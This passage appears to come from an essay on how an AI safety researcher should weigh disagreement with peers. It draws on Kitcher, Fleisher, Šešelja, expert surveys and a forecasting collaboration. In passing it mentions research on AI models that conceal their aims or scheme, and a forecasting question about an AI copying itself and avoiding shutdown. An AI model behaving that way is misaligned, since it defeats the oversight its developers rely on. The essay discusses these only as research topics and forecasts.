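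If journals, funders and hiring committees all favour the same topics, a scientist who thinks a neglected one matters more may harm her career by pursuing it, even if many of her colleagues privately agree. The consensus then partly reflects which topics help careers. Yudkowsky objects that under a general rule of deference, everyone who noticed such a problem would conclude that the experts must know better, so nobody would act on it.

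He wants people to judge in each case whether somebody had both the knowledge and the incentive to get it right, rather than distrust experts in general. He thinks they should spend most of their time on the question itself, spend less on how reliable they and the experts are, and correct their estimates of reliability when results come in.

He gives an example in which he should have given way. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, wanted to teach people not to be swayed by sunk costs, the time or money they have already spent and can't recover. Salamon proposed improvising a class to see what happened. He heard her reasons, judged that he was more likely to be right, and worked on a careful script for about two months. The script failed badly. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at telling which of them was thinking more clearly, and that he should avoid holding out against her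 in such cases. AI safety researchers rarely get such a clear result so quickly, at least about whether a research agenda is relevant.

Readers who liked the book had reservations. The forum post *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* agrees that people should judge case by case whether experts could have missed an idea, but finds this fairly obvious and reports never having encountered the extreme modesty that Yudkowsky attacks. *Book review* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, points out that if the average voter could easily see how to fix these institutions, somebody would probably have fixed them. People who think they see a fix therefore need decent evidence that they are above average.

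### Reporting one's own impression

A person who thinks for herself gives others a reading of the evidence they didn't already have, but they lose it if she adjusts her view to match theirs before reporting it. Lewis therefore advises people to publish their credence "by my lights".

In the previous section's example, one agenda in eight would help, so the odds start at 1 to 7, and each independent approval triples them. Ana approves of an agenda and reports odds of 3 to 7, a credence of 0.30. Ben also approves, but he has heard Ana's verdict, so he combines it with his own and reports 9 to 7, or 0.56. A funder who takes these for two independent assessments will multiply the starting odds by three for Ana and by nine for Ben, which gives 27 to 7, or 0.79. The correct figure is Ben's 0.56, because the funder has counted Ana's approval twice. If Ben had reported 0.30 as his own impression,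 she could have combined the two correctly.

A researcher might write that she would give the agenda a 30% chance of helping on her own assessment alone, and 18% after hearing from a reviewer. Lewis rarely sees people draw this distinction outside the effective altruist and rationalist communities. He thinks this is one reason why both excessive modesty and an overconfident reaction against it are common. People who draw the distinction can contribute an independent view without feigning certainty.

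### Demoting the people who disagree

If a researcher holds firm by deciding that her critic must be a worse judge than she thought, since he got this question wrong, the critic can reason the same way about her. Elga's horse-race example was aimed at this kind of reasoning, and Kelly agrees with him that allowing it as a general rule would be absurd.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen faced this problem over David Lewis's theory that infinitely many other worlds are as real as our own. Van Inwagen thought the theory was false, but he couldn't find a mistake that Lewis had overlooked. His best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked and that he couldn't communicate. Elgin, who also rejects the theory, thinks it very unlikely that she has any such insight. She can't believe the theory, but she doesn't conclude that Lewis was a poor reasoner.

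Kelly allows demotion in some cases. Suppose a student begins a seminar thinking that a classmate is her equal. Over the term they often disagree, and when she raises objections, his answers are weak and miss the point. She may reasonably come to think less of his judgement, even though her only evidence comes from questions on which they disagree. But this is reasonable only if his answers really are weak, and if she is too attached to her own position to see their merits, she may not be able to tell.

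An AI safety researcher can partly guard against this by following the Independence rule and discounting a critic only for faults that a neutral colleague could check, such as misdescribing her experiment.

### An argument that cranks can use too

Anyone can dismiss a consensus by blaming bad incentives. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine can say that physicists reject it to protect their grants and reputations, and some of what he says about grants may be true. Yudkowsky himself warns in his book chapter *Living in an Inadequate World* that building a general picture of where society fails is "a pretty perilous undertaking".

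One of Yudkowsky's medical examples shows how easily such a picture can mislead. After doctors failed to diagnose a complaint of his, he treated it successfully with an imported antifungal product. A reader replied that doctors often treat the most likely cause first and rely on the patient to come back if that doesn't work. Yudkowsky already knew that the earlier treatment had failed, which is valuable information, so his success was not much evidence of a failure in medicine.

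His reply to the problem of cranks is that they can misuse any advice about reasoning, including good advice. Someone who is dreaming may not realise it, but it doesn't follow that people who are awake can't know they are awake. Kelly similarly holds that someone who reasons well can be justified even though someone who reasons badly feels equally sure. This answers the claim that nobody may ever trust herself against the experts, but it is little help to someone trying to find out whether she is a crank.

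People also tend to expect too much of the argument from incentives. If incentives lead reviewers to reject good and bad agendas equally often, a researcher whose credence in her agenda fell from 0.30 to 0.18 after a rejection may return to 0.30, but she has no reason to go higher. If she thinks there is only an even chance that incentives explain the rejection, she should end at about 0.24. If she examines the reviewers' incentives, she also has to examine her own, including her salary and reputation.

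## The case for lowering confidence but continuing the work

A researcher who lowers her credence in an agenda from 0.30 to 0.18 after a rejection still has to decide whether to keep working on it. She can accept that her critics' disagreement is evidence against the agenda, and then ask separately whether it is still the best use of her time. It may be, because that also depends on what she is good at, what she would learn and how many people are already working on the alternatives.

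### From Laudan's pursuit to Fleisher's endorsement

Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, and he also proposed a test for when pursuit is rational. He applied it to *research traditions*, families of theories that share assumptions and methods. For example, an old tradition might have solved fifty problems and now solve one more each year, while a new one has solved five in two years. On Laudan's account, scientists should accept the old tradition but may reasonably pursue the new one, because it is progressing faster. Barbara von Eckardt criticised this test in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), with particular attention to cognitive science, whose prospects were then in dispute. The test is also of limited use to the AI safety researcher, because she might pass it easily by improving her methods every year while her colleagues still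 doubt that she is solving the right problems.

In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher describes more fully what pursuing a theory one doubts is like. He imagines an entomologist, Ellie, who studies the colourful Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use them to signal to one another. Nobody has done the behavioural studies that would test this, and Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely. But few entomologists are working on the signalling hypothesis, so she takes it up, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

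Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude *endorsement*. Someone who endorses a theory argues for it, feels obliged to answer objections to it, reasons from it and plans her research around it. She doesn't drop it at the first bad result. She must also think it could still be true, and she must aim to help the field find things out. Ellie uses the theory as a premise, as Elgin's paleontologists do with their views of the Neanderthals, but she also acts as its advocate.

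Fleisher thinks people should not believe a claim they consider more likely false than true, but may endorse it. *A Defense of Endorsement* sorts the reasons for endorsing a theory into two kinds. Some concern the theory's promise. For example, it may be easy to test or suggest useful analogies, as when early atomic theorists pictured atoms as billiard balls. Others are social. For example, few people may be working on the theory, or a committed advocate may keep the field from agreeing too early. The fact that nobody else is working on a theory can be a good reason to work on it, even though, as Fleisher points out, it is if anything a reason to doubt the theory.

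Endorsement applies only within research. When people place bets, build things or advise governments, Fleisher wants them to go by their credences. So the AI safety researcher could argue in a paper that her methods will work on more capable models. But if a company preparing to release such a model asked her whether it could rely on her methods, she should base her answer on her credence of 0.18.

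### Kitcher's division of labour

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, shows why a field may need people like Ellie. In the 1770s, nearly every European chemist believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagines that in 1787 the evidence favoured this theory by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment then reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch at once. A ruler who wanted chemistry to reach the truth would prefer some of them to switch more slowly, because the evidence was nearly balanced.

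Suppose that agenda A has a 0.6 chance of being the right approach and agenda B a 0.2 chance, that at most one of them is right, and that everyone agrees on these figures. Work on the wrong approach achieves nothing. On the right one, each researcher halves the remaining chance of failure, so one person succeeds with probability 1/2, two with 3/4 and three with 7/8. The first researcher on A therefore adds 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.30 to the field's chance of success, and the first on B adds 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.10. Each later researcher on an agenda adds half as much as the one before, so the second on A adds 0.15 and the third 0.075. If each new person joins the agenda where they add most, the first six choose A, A, B, A, B and A, in that order.

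| Researcher | Adds on A | Adds on B | Should join |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.10 | A |
| Third | 0.075 | 0.10 | B |
| Fourth | 0.075 | 0.05 | A |
| Fifth | 0.0375 | 0.05 | B |
| Sixth | 0.0375 | 0.025 | A |

If four people work on A and two on B, the field succeeds with probability 0.71. If all six work on A, the probability is 0.59, and adding more people to A could never raise it above 0.60. The third researcher joins B while still thinking that A is three times as likely to be right. A funder can reason the same way. The foundation Open Philanthropy did something similar when it supported MIRI's mathematical research despite doubting it.

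The halving rule is a case of a formula in Kitcher's paper, in which n researchers succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance that the approach is right, and k measures how much each person helps (about 0.69 when each halves the chance of failure). Kitcher shows that with N researchers in all, the best number on A is

n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k

In this example, n is N/2 + 0.79. A's advantage therefore justifies only one or two extra people, however large the field is, because the example assumes that each approach quickly runs out of useful work for newcomers. That may not be true of a real agenda.

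Kitcher did not think the distinction between belief and pursuit was enough to explain why anyone should join B. He reasoned that someone who wants true beliefs should presumably pursue the better-supported theory, because work on a theory that is probably false is likely to lead to more false beliefs. Pursuing the other theory starts to look rational only when she considers what other people are doing. The forum post *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* replies that when the odds are 0.51 to 0.49, a scientist who cares only about truth would suspend judgement and be glad to explore both theories. Even when the evidence is less balanced, she might prefer the neglected theory because there is more left to discover. This seems right, at least if somebody can test the neglected theory.

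Kitcher's own solution relies on ambition. Suppose that whoever succeeds wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful agenda is equally likely to be the winner. As more people join A, each person's chance of winning shrinks. In the example above, a sixth person would have a 0.098 chance of winning if she joined A and a 0.10 chance if she were the first to join B, so she would choose B. Ambitious researchers would split five to one and succeed with probability 0.68, which is better than if they all chose A but worse than the best split. Fleisher objects that people shouldn't need a selfish motive to make the sensible choice. A researcher who wants the field to succeed can count the difference she would make as a reason for endorsing B.

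### When one more person makes little difference

Some agendas achieve almost nothing until enough people are working on them. Kitcher models this with a second formula, in which the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as more people join. Suppose A and B each need ten people to reach their full potential and A already has nine. A tenth person would add about 0.017 to the chance of success on A, but only 0.006 as the first person on B. If five newcomers joined B together, they would add 0.10. Kitcher concludes that a field can benefit if laboratory heads can move a whole group at once. By the same reasoning, a lone AI safety researcher shouldn't assume that she is helping the field just because nobody else works on her agenda.

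The calculations also assume that everyone knows the chances of success and how many people are working on each agenda. Kitcher admits that this is an idealisation, but thinks scientists often have a rough sense of whether an approach has too many people or too few. Michael Weisberg's project page, also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes a more serious criticism that he and Ryan Muldoon make. They argue that the models behave quite differently when two key assumptions are slightly weakened, so the models can't show that competition for credit will divide a field well. This casts doubt on relying on ambition to divide the work, but not on the case for dividing it.

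It also matters which researchers change direction. The researcher has spent three years learning to hide and find goals in small models, and she would be a beginner at almost anything else. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* points out that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice, which makes training and recruitment important. If too many people work on an agenda, it may be easier to send newcomers elsewhere than to retrain current researchers.

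### Two pressures on a disagreeing scientist

Cocchiaro and Trpin describe a conflict they call the puzzle of scientific disagreement. Many epistemologists are conciliationists, who think that people should become less confident when a peer disagrees with them. But many philosophers of science think that a scientist may hold firm in such cases, and that science benefits when she does. For example, Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up, which ensured that somebody explored every way of saving the theory.

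Cocchiaro and Trpin consider the possibility that the evidence is too weak to single out one reasonable opinion. Two scientists could then disagree without either having reasoned badly, as Borge and Lo Guercio say of their doctors. But Cocchiaro and Trpin reply that at least one of the two must still be further from the truth, and neither knows which. A scientist who wants to be accurate therefore has a reason to adjust her opinion, even if her original one was rational.

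They conclude that both pressures are real, and they list four factors that help to decide which should prevail.

- **Further evidence.** If more evidence is likely to arrive, holding firm can stop a field from settling on the wrong answer. If two people using the same method disagree about a settled matter of fact, they should usually give way. The AI safety researcher can expect new evidence about whether her methods work on each generation of models, but perhaps not about systems far more capable than people.
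- **Benefit to the group.** A scientist has more reason to hold firm when her doing so keeps a different approach alive. This reason is weak if dozens of others are already defending the same approach.
- **Context.** Early in a pandemic, scientists must give advice before they have resolved their disagreements. Either response can then be reasonable, depending on how much evidence there is and how urgent the decision is.
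- **Values.** One scientist may hold firm because she puts caution first, another because she prizes individual freedom. Cocchiaro and Trpin offer this mainly as a description of how scientists behave, and they leave open whether such values can make a belief rational.

Cocchiaro and Trpin don't claim that these factors add up to a rule, and they don't, but their examples help more. Climate scientists who use different methods disagree about how much the Earth will warm if carbon dioxide doubles, and the field would lose something if they all adopted one method. In a dispute about mRNA vaccines, by contrast, one side was measuring how well the vaccines protect people and the other was asking whether vaccinated people take more risks. A more conciliatory response would help them see they are studying different parts of the same question. The researcher should also check whether she and her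 critics are addressing different questions, since a colleague who says her work "will not help" may be disputing the danger, the work's relevance to it, or the progress being made.

Cocchiaro and Trpin also set two limits on the defence of holding firm. A scientist who holds firm for the good of the group must still treat her peers' disagreement as a sign that she may be wrong, and she must consider what will happen if she is wrong and people act on her findings. Giesecke, who opposed strict lockdowns, advised Sweden's public health agency, and several studies have concluded that stricter measures would have greatly reduced the harm to people there.

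Much of the puzzle is resolved if scientists can lower their confidence and keep working. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, argues that critics of conciliationism often confuse revising a belief with changing a line of research. Continued investigation produces new evidence, and an investigator can suspend judgement while gathering it. In the paper's simulations, conciliation did not harm groups whose members were willing to explore. Trpin co-wrote both papers, and the second suggests that science could get many of the benefits described in the first from people who persist in their work without holding firm in their beliefs.

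### What opponents owe each other

A researcher can continue doubtful work only if other people tolerate it. In *Withstanding tensions*, Straßer, Šešelja and Wieland proposed a norm of *epistemic tolerance* for scientists who think one another wrong. In the lecture *Scientific Disagreements*, Šešelja (2026) gives three conditions for this tolerance. First, the scientist must object to her opponent's position, since a view she shares doesn't need tolerating. Second, she must have some reason to think the position may still be rational. Third, tolerance must have a limit, so she need not tolerate a position she has good reason to consider futile.

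It is hard to recognise that an opponent is rational when convinced that he is wrong. Šešelja therefore suggests some signs that a scientist can check without deciding who is right. For example, the debate may be long-running or have many experts on both sides. The two sides may also value different things in a theory, such as how much it explains and how well it fits with accepted knowledge. These signs are all typical of disagreements in which both sides have reasoned well, though none of them proves that the opponent has done so.

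Šešelja thinks that toleration in this sense gives a scientist a duty to treat her opponent's position as a possible serious challenge to her own and to stay in critical exchange with him. She shouldn't ignore his work or publicly call it futile, whether at conferences, in teaching or in funding decisions. Journal editors should encourage the two camps to comment on each other's papers. An AI safety researcher who lowers her credence in her agenda therefore still has to answer her colleagues' strongest objections for as long as she pursues it, and they have to answer hers.

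Šešelja's main example is continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912. The chief objection was that nobody could explain what moved the continents. Alexander du Toit found more evidence for drift in the early 1920s, and Arthur Holmes and others suggested mechanisms later in the decade. Some North American scientists still considered the theory futile and even ridiculed it. Researchers largely abandoned it for about thirty years, until it returned in the 1960s as part of plate tectonics. Kitcher uses the same case and is glad that du Toit and a few others persisted, although he accepts that persisting may have been irrational. Šešelja thinks the theory was worth pursuing given the arguments available at the time.

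The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers had a similar history. According to Šešelja, the 1954 study that seemed to refute it relied on a method already known to be unreliable. In 1983, a major Australian gastroenterology conference accepted 56 of the 67 abstracts it received but rejected the one from Marshall and Warren.

Both examples show what a field can lose by dismissing a theory too early, but they also show a weakness in the norm. The scientists who ridiculed drift thought it was futile, so they could have claimed to be respecting the limits of toleration. Šešelja's signs would have helped there, because drift had able defenders and had been debated for years. The signs offer less protection to a new agenda with two or three supporters, which has had no time to attract experts or a long debate.

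### Working hard on something one doubts

Ellie is imaginary, and real people may find it harder to spend years on a theory they think is probably false. *Scientific Method and Scientific Madness* recounts a historical case that the philosophers Dang and Bright have discussed. The physicist William Henry Bragg proposed that X-rays and gamma rays were particles, each made of a positive and a negative part bound together, though he knew that some of the evidence was against him. The theory was wrong, but it stimulated research that contributed to X-ray crystallography, a way of working out the structure of crystals. The case shows that a scientist can develop a theory productively while admitting that not all the evidence supports it, although it doesn't show that Bragg thought his theory was probably false.

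Fleisher also cites psychological experiments in which groups reasoned better when their members began by disagreeing. This supports having advocates on each side, but people who argue for what they believe may be at least as useful as people like Ellie. Jackson, in *How Low Can You Go?*, argues that philosophers, at least, should instead believe their theories while having only middling to low credence in them. This difference matters little in practice, because Jackson and Fleisher agree that a researcher can be committed to a theory without being confident that it is true.

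Enthusiasm also affects how much people achieve. Fleisher considers excitement about a theory a legitimate reason to pursue it, though a bad reason to believe it. But an enthusiastic advocate may gradually persuade herself that the theory is true. If the researcher's credence has drifted from 0.18 back to 0.30 after a year of defending the agenda, she should be able to name the result that justified the change.

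### Whether the position excuses any project

Fleisher argues that nobody may endorse a theory she knows to be false, such as racist pseudo-science or the denial that people are changing the climate. He adds that moral reasons against endorsing a theory override any benefit to research. These rules are his reply to critics who might worry that anyone can defend a pet project by saying that she doesn't believe in it but the field needs variety. The first rule excludes very little in AI safety, because hardly anyone can know that an agenda will fail.

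A researcher's reasons for endorsing a theory must also be ones that scientific standards recognise. Suppose hunger makes people think less well, and working on a certain theory would put her in a laboratory near a good sandwich shop. She would then do slightly better research, but Fleisher denies that the sandwiches are a scientific reason to endorse the theory, because no field's standards count them as one. Rare skills or equipment for an agenda, however, do count in its favour.

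Fleisher's condition of *inertia* is more worrying. In his formal account, a theory becomes much more valuable to a researcher once she has endorsed it, so she stays with it even if its probability falls sharply. He wants to prevent people from abandoning costly research at the first sign of trouble, since objections sometimes turn out to be misleading. But having chosen an agenda three years ago is not in itself a reason to continue, and she can directly count the skills, software and collaborators she has gained since then as reasons.

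Research is also harder to separate from practical advice in AI safety than in entomology. Nobody is likely to come to harm if Ellie overstates the case for signalling. But if a safety researcher writes that her methods will detect hidden goals in future models, a developer may rely on that claim. Fleisher recognises that readers may mistake an assertion for a belief, but he thinks the benefits of vigorous debate outweigh the occasional confusion. His argument is less convincing when the confusion could contribute to the release of a dangerous system. The researcher can avoid most of the problem by stating her credence in the paper.

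### What probability is too low

In Kitcher's framework, there is no fixed probability below which everyone should abandon an agenda, because the cutoff depends on how many people are working on the alternatives. If agenda A again has a 0.6 chance of being right, and one person is working on A and nobody on B, the next person should choose B only if B's chance is above 0.30. The threshold falls to 0.075 with three people on A, about 0.02 with five, and about 0.0006 with ten.

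The last figure should make people suspicious, because nobody can tell an agenda with a 0.0006 chance of being right from one with a tenth of that chance, and a field could invent hundreds of either kind. When the probabilities are this small, neglect is a weak reason to pursue an agenda without some further sign of promise, such as a test that takes little work and could soon show whether the idea is any good.

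A more useful comparison is with the best other job the researcher could do. Suppose that three people, including her, work on her agenda, and four work on a rival with a 0.4 chance of being right. Assume that the halving rule applies to both and that her reviewers' verdicts are no evidence about the rival. If her credence in her own agenda is p, she adds p/8 to the chance of success by staying. As the fifth person on the rival, she would add 0.4/32 = 0.0125. The two are equal when p is 0.10. After one independent rejection her credence is 0.18 and she should stay, after two it is about 0.10 and the choice hardly matters, and after three it is 0.05 and she should move. Her experience would lower the threshold for moving, because she would be less useful on the rival at first. But if the rival had only two people, she would add 0.05 there, and she should have moved even at her original credence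 of 0.30.

The value of dividing a field between theories also depends on how soon it needs an answer. Kitcher compares putting everyone on the likelier of two theories with dividing them to find out which is true. Suppose the theories have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and putting everyone on one theory is worth 100 if it is true and −100 if it is false. Backing the likelier theory then has an expected value of 10. If a divided field has an even chance of finding out which theory is true, and that discovery is worth 60, dividing the field has an expected value of 30 and is the better choice. If the discovery comes so late that it is worth only 15, the expected value falls to 7.5, and everyone should work on the likelier theory. A researcher who expects dangerous AI systems within two years therefore has less reason to continue an unlikely agenda than one who expects them in twenty, even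 if both give it the same chance of being right.

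## Who disagrees about AI safety, and whose judgement counts

If the researcher's critics knew too little to judge her agenda, all three positions would let her keep her confidence and continue her work. The positions conflict only when the critics are her epistemic peers, or nearly so. Her critics might be machine learning researchers, fellow safety researchers or scholars who study the harms of today's AI. These groups know different things and may doubt her work for different reasons.

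### What most experts accept

Few AI researchers dismiss safety research altogether. In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. They broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority, but were less sure how great the risks are. Most (68%) thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, thought there was at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

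*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Favouring a pause does not imply confidence in any safety agenda, since someone might want one because she thinks none of the current agendas will work in time.

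Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then can revise their own. After three rounds, the experts on average thought that 18 of the risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, they put the chance at 21.5%. Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical precautions, including environmental harm and inequality with unemployment. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did more than a million deaths, so an expert could accept all these figures and still think an AI takeover very unlikely.

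Experts also agree about which problems need study. Researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the list of research priorities that followed. The list covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release and preparing society for failures. It includes tests that still work when a model can detect the test or conceals its aims. The researcher's work on hidden goals fits that description, but so do her rivals' methods.

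In *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated 105 areas of safety and security research separately for importance and tractability (how far further work is likely to get). Tests for dangerous capabilities, including deception, and better oversight of AI agents ranked among the most promising. An average over 53 people can hide sharp disagreement among the few who know an area well, which interviews are better at finding. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to standard views than expected and found the field more divided than an outsider might think.

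### Whether ignorance explains the doubt

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements by surveying 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average ratings are below. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

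| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

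The groups disagree widely about the danger, but doubting it evidently doesn't stop people from valuing safety research. On average, no group thinks safety work is a waste of time, and the industry researchers rejected that idea most firmly.

The sample is small, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. Ten participants were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so only seven of the ten seem to have rated these statements.

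Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract says that 21% had heard of the idea, which overstates participants' ignorance. The least concerned participants tended to know the least. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest, but that 15% is only three or four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

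Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, safety researchers can discount many sceptics, who might change their minds if they read more. But scepticism may instead cause the unfamiliarity. Someone who hears the basic idea and finds it far-fetched has little reason to read about it, whereas someone who finds it alarming may spend years on it.

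Suppose 1,000 machine learning researchers hear a short talk about AI risk, and 200 of them come away worried. Half of those 200 go on to study the subject, as do 5% of the other 800, and studying it changes nobody's mind. Of the 140 people who now know the subject, 100 (71%) are worried, compared with 100 (12%) of the 860 who don't. The people who know the subject are six times as likely to be worried because worried people were more likely to study it.

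Field's survey cannot separate these explanations, because it measured knowledge and opinion at the same time. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not discuss the subject. None of the texts clearly changed people's views, but a text that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test of how knowledge affects opinion.

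A sceptic could also draw the opposite conclusion, that the worried people are the ones who lack the relevant knowledge. Participants who knew more about Markov random fields, a technical topic in machine learning, were more likely to think AGI too far away to worry about. That correlation (0.28) is slightly stronger than the one between familiarity with instrumental convergence and concern about catastrophe, but both are too weak for either side to infer much from them. Knowing a field's vocabulary is also not the same as having thought about its questions. Half of the participants (51%) agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence".

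### Experts who have taken a side

According to the philosopher Christopher McMahon, impartial experts are hard to find because people who know enough to judge a dispute have usually taken a side in it, and anyone who hasn't may not know enough.

Machine learning researchers outside AI safety understand how training shapes a network, so they can judge whether the safety researcher's methods really find hidden goals in small models. But many of them know much less about the arguments for expecting far more capable systems to behave in the same way. They also aren't neutral, since many of them build the technology whose dangers are in dispute.

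Scholars of present-day harms, who often call their field AI ethics, know how AI systems affect people in practice and have long criticized the safety field's priorities. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an article in *Science*, judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate as companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. These scholars have no special knowledge of how superhuman systems would behave, but they have thought hard about what a measurement shows. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Several interviewees, including technical researchers, complained that researchers reduce harm to a single score without checking that the score captures it. Such a critic could usefully ask what a 95% detection rate for deliberately planted goals measures.

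Bo and colleagues also found that technical researchers worked across disciplines less often than others and placed less value on studies with human participants. The same dilemma applies here, because Bo and colleagues have expertise in such studies themselves.

Safety specialists know the field's research agendas best. But many entered the field because they already thought AI was dangerous, and their jobs depend on other people thinking so too. Their agreement that AI is dangerous is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from their numbers. Their judgement is more useful on whether an agenda is relevant to reducing that danger, because believing AI is dangerous doesn't commit them to a particular way of making it safer.

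A critic's known leanings can make some of their verdicts more informative. Suppose safety specialists are generous to one another, and approve 90% of the agendas that would help and 80% of those that wouldn't. If the researcher's credence that an agenda would help is 0.30, one approval raises it only to about 0.33. But the specialists reject only 10% of good agendas and 20% of bad ones, so one rejection lowers it to 0.18, which is as far as a rejection from the much harsher reviewers in the earlier example would lower it.

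### The charge of insularity

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the journalist Celia Ford describes safety research as a close-knit community whose members can mistake groupthink for truth. Many safety researchers work for companies or nonprofits, post their findings on forums before or instead of sending them to journals, and live among their colleagues in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of the field's money comes from a few donors. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is Transformer's main funder. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. When David Krueger, a professor of AI, asked safety researchers outside universities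 why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Ford also quotes a group of scientists who compare research on scheming by AI systems with research on ape language fifty years ago, which suffered from confirmation bias. They write that most papers reporting scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors in a community that already expects very powerful AI soon. If a researcher studies hidden goals, the papers that support her assumptions may therefore not be independent of one another.

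Some readers of Transformer objected. One thought most of the critique was a few years out of date, because training organisations now recruit well beyond the original community and the research takes place in companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits. This reader also pointed to the variety of research agendas and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another noted that most participants in MATS, a leading training programme, publish at a main conference, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried to attract academics with £15 million in grants. Ford acknowledges that peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, since overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do it. But a reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed with her that the community spends too little time checking its assumptions.

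The variety of agendas is the best of these replies. People who have staked their careers on rival agendas have good reason to look for one another's mistakes, whereas a wide range of employers doesn't guarantee a wide range of opinion if the same donors fund them and the same programmes train their staff. Variety helps less with assumptions that all the rivals share. The researcher needs an outside critic to test those, and she may have to explain a good deal before his judgement is useful.

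Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, makes the related complaint that the field has traditionally excluded the public by design. This matters a great deal for politics but less for deciding who can judge a technical agenda.

### Eight weeks of argument

If people doubted AI risk mainly out of ignorance, sceptics who studied the arguments at length should come to share the worry. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, came close to testing this with a project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

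The project recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant subjects. All 11 concerned participants were experts in relevant subjects. They were not a random sample, because they had been suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

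Between the start and the end, the median estimate of the chance rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The sceptics did not cause all of that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates explained that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The project gives much better evidence than Field's reading test does that people can understand the case for concern and still reject it. It is weaker evidence about machine learning researchers who have never encountered the arguments, because most of these sceptics were generalists who were good at forecasting.

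Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers could change a person's mind about the main dispute, and wanted ones that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

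Rosenberg and colleagues give an example that shows why even a good crux resolves so little of the disagreement. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain warning sign will appear. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. The warning would more than triple her estimate but leave it far below 20%.

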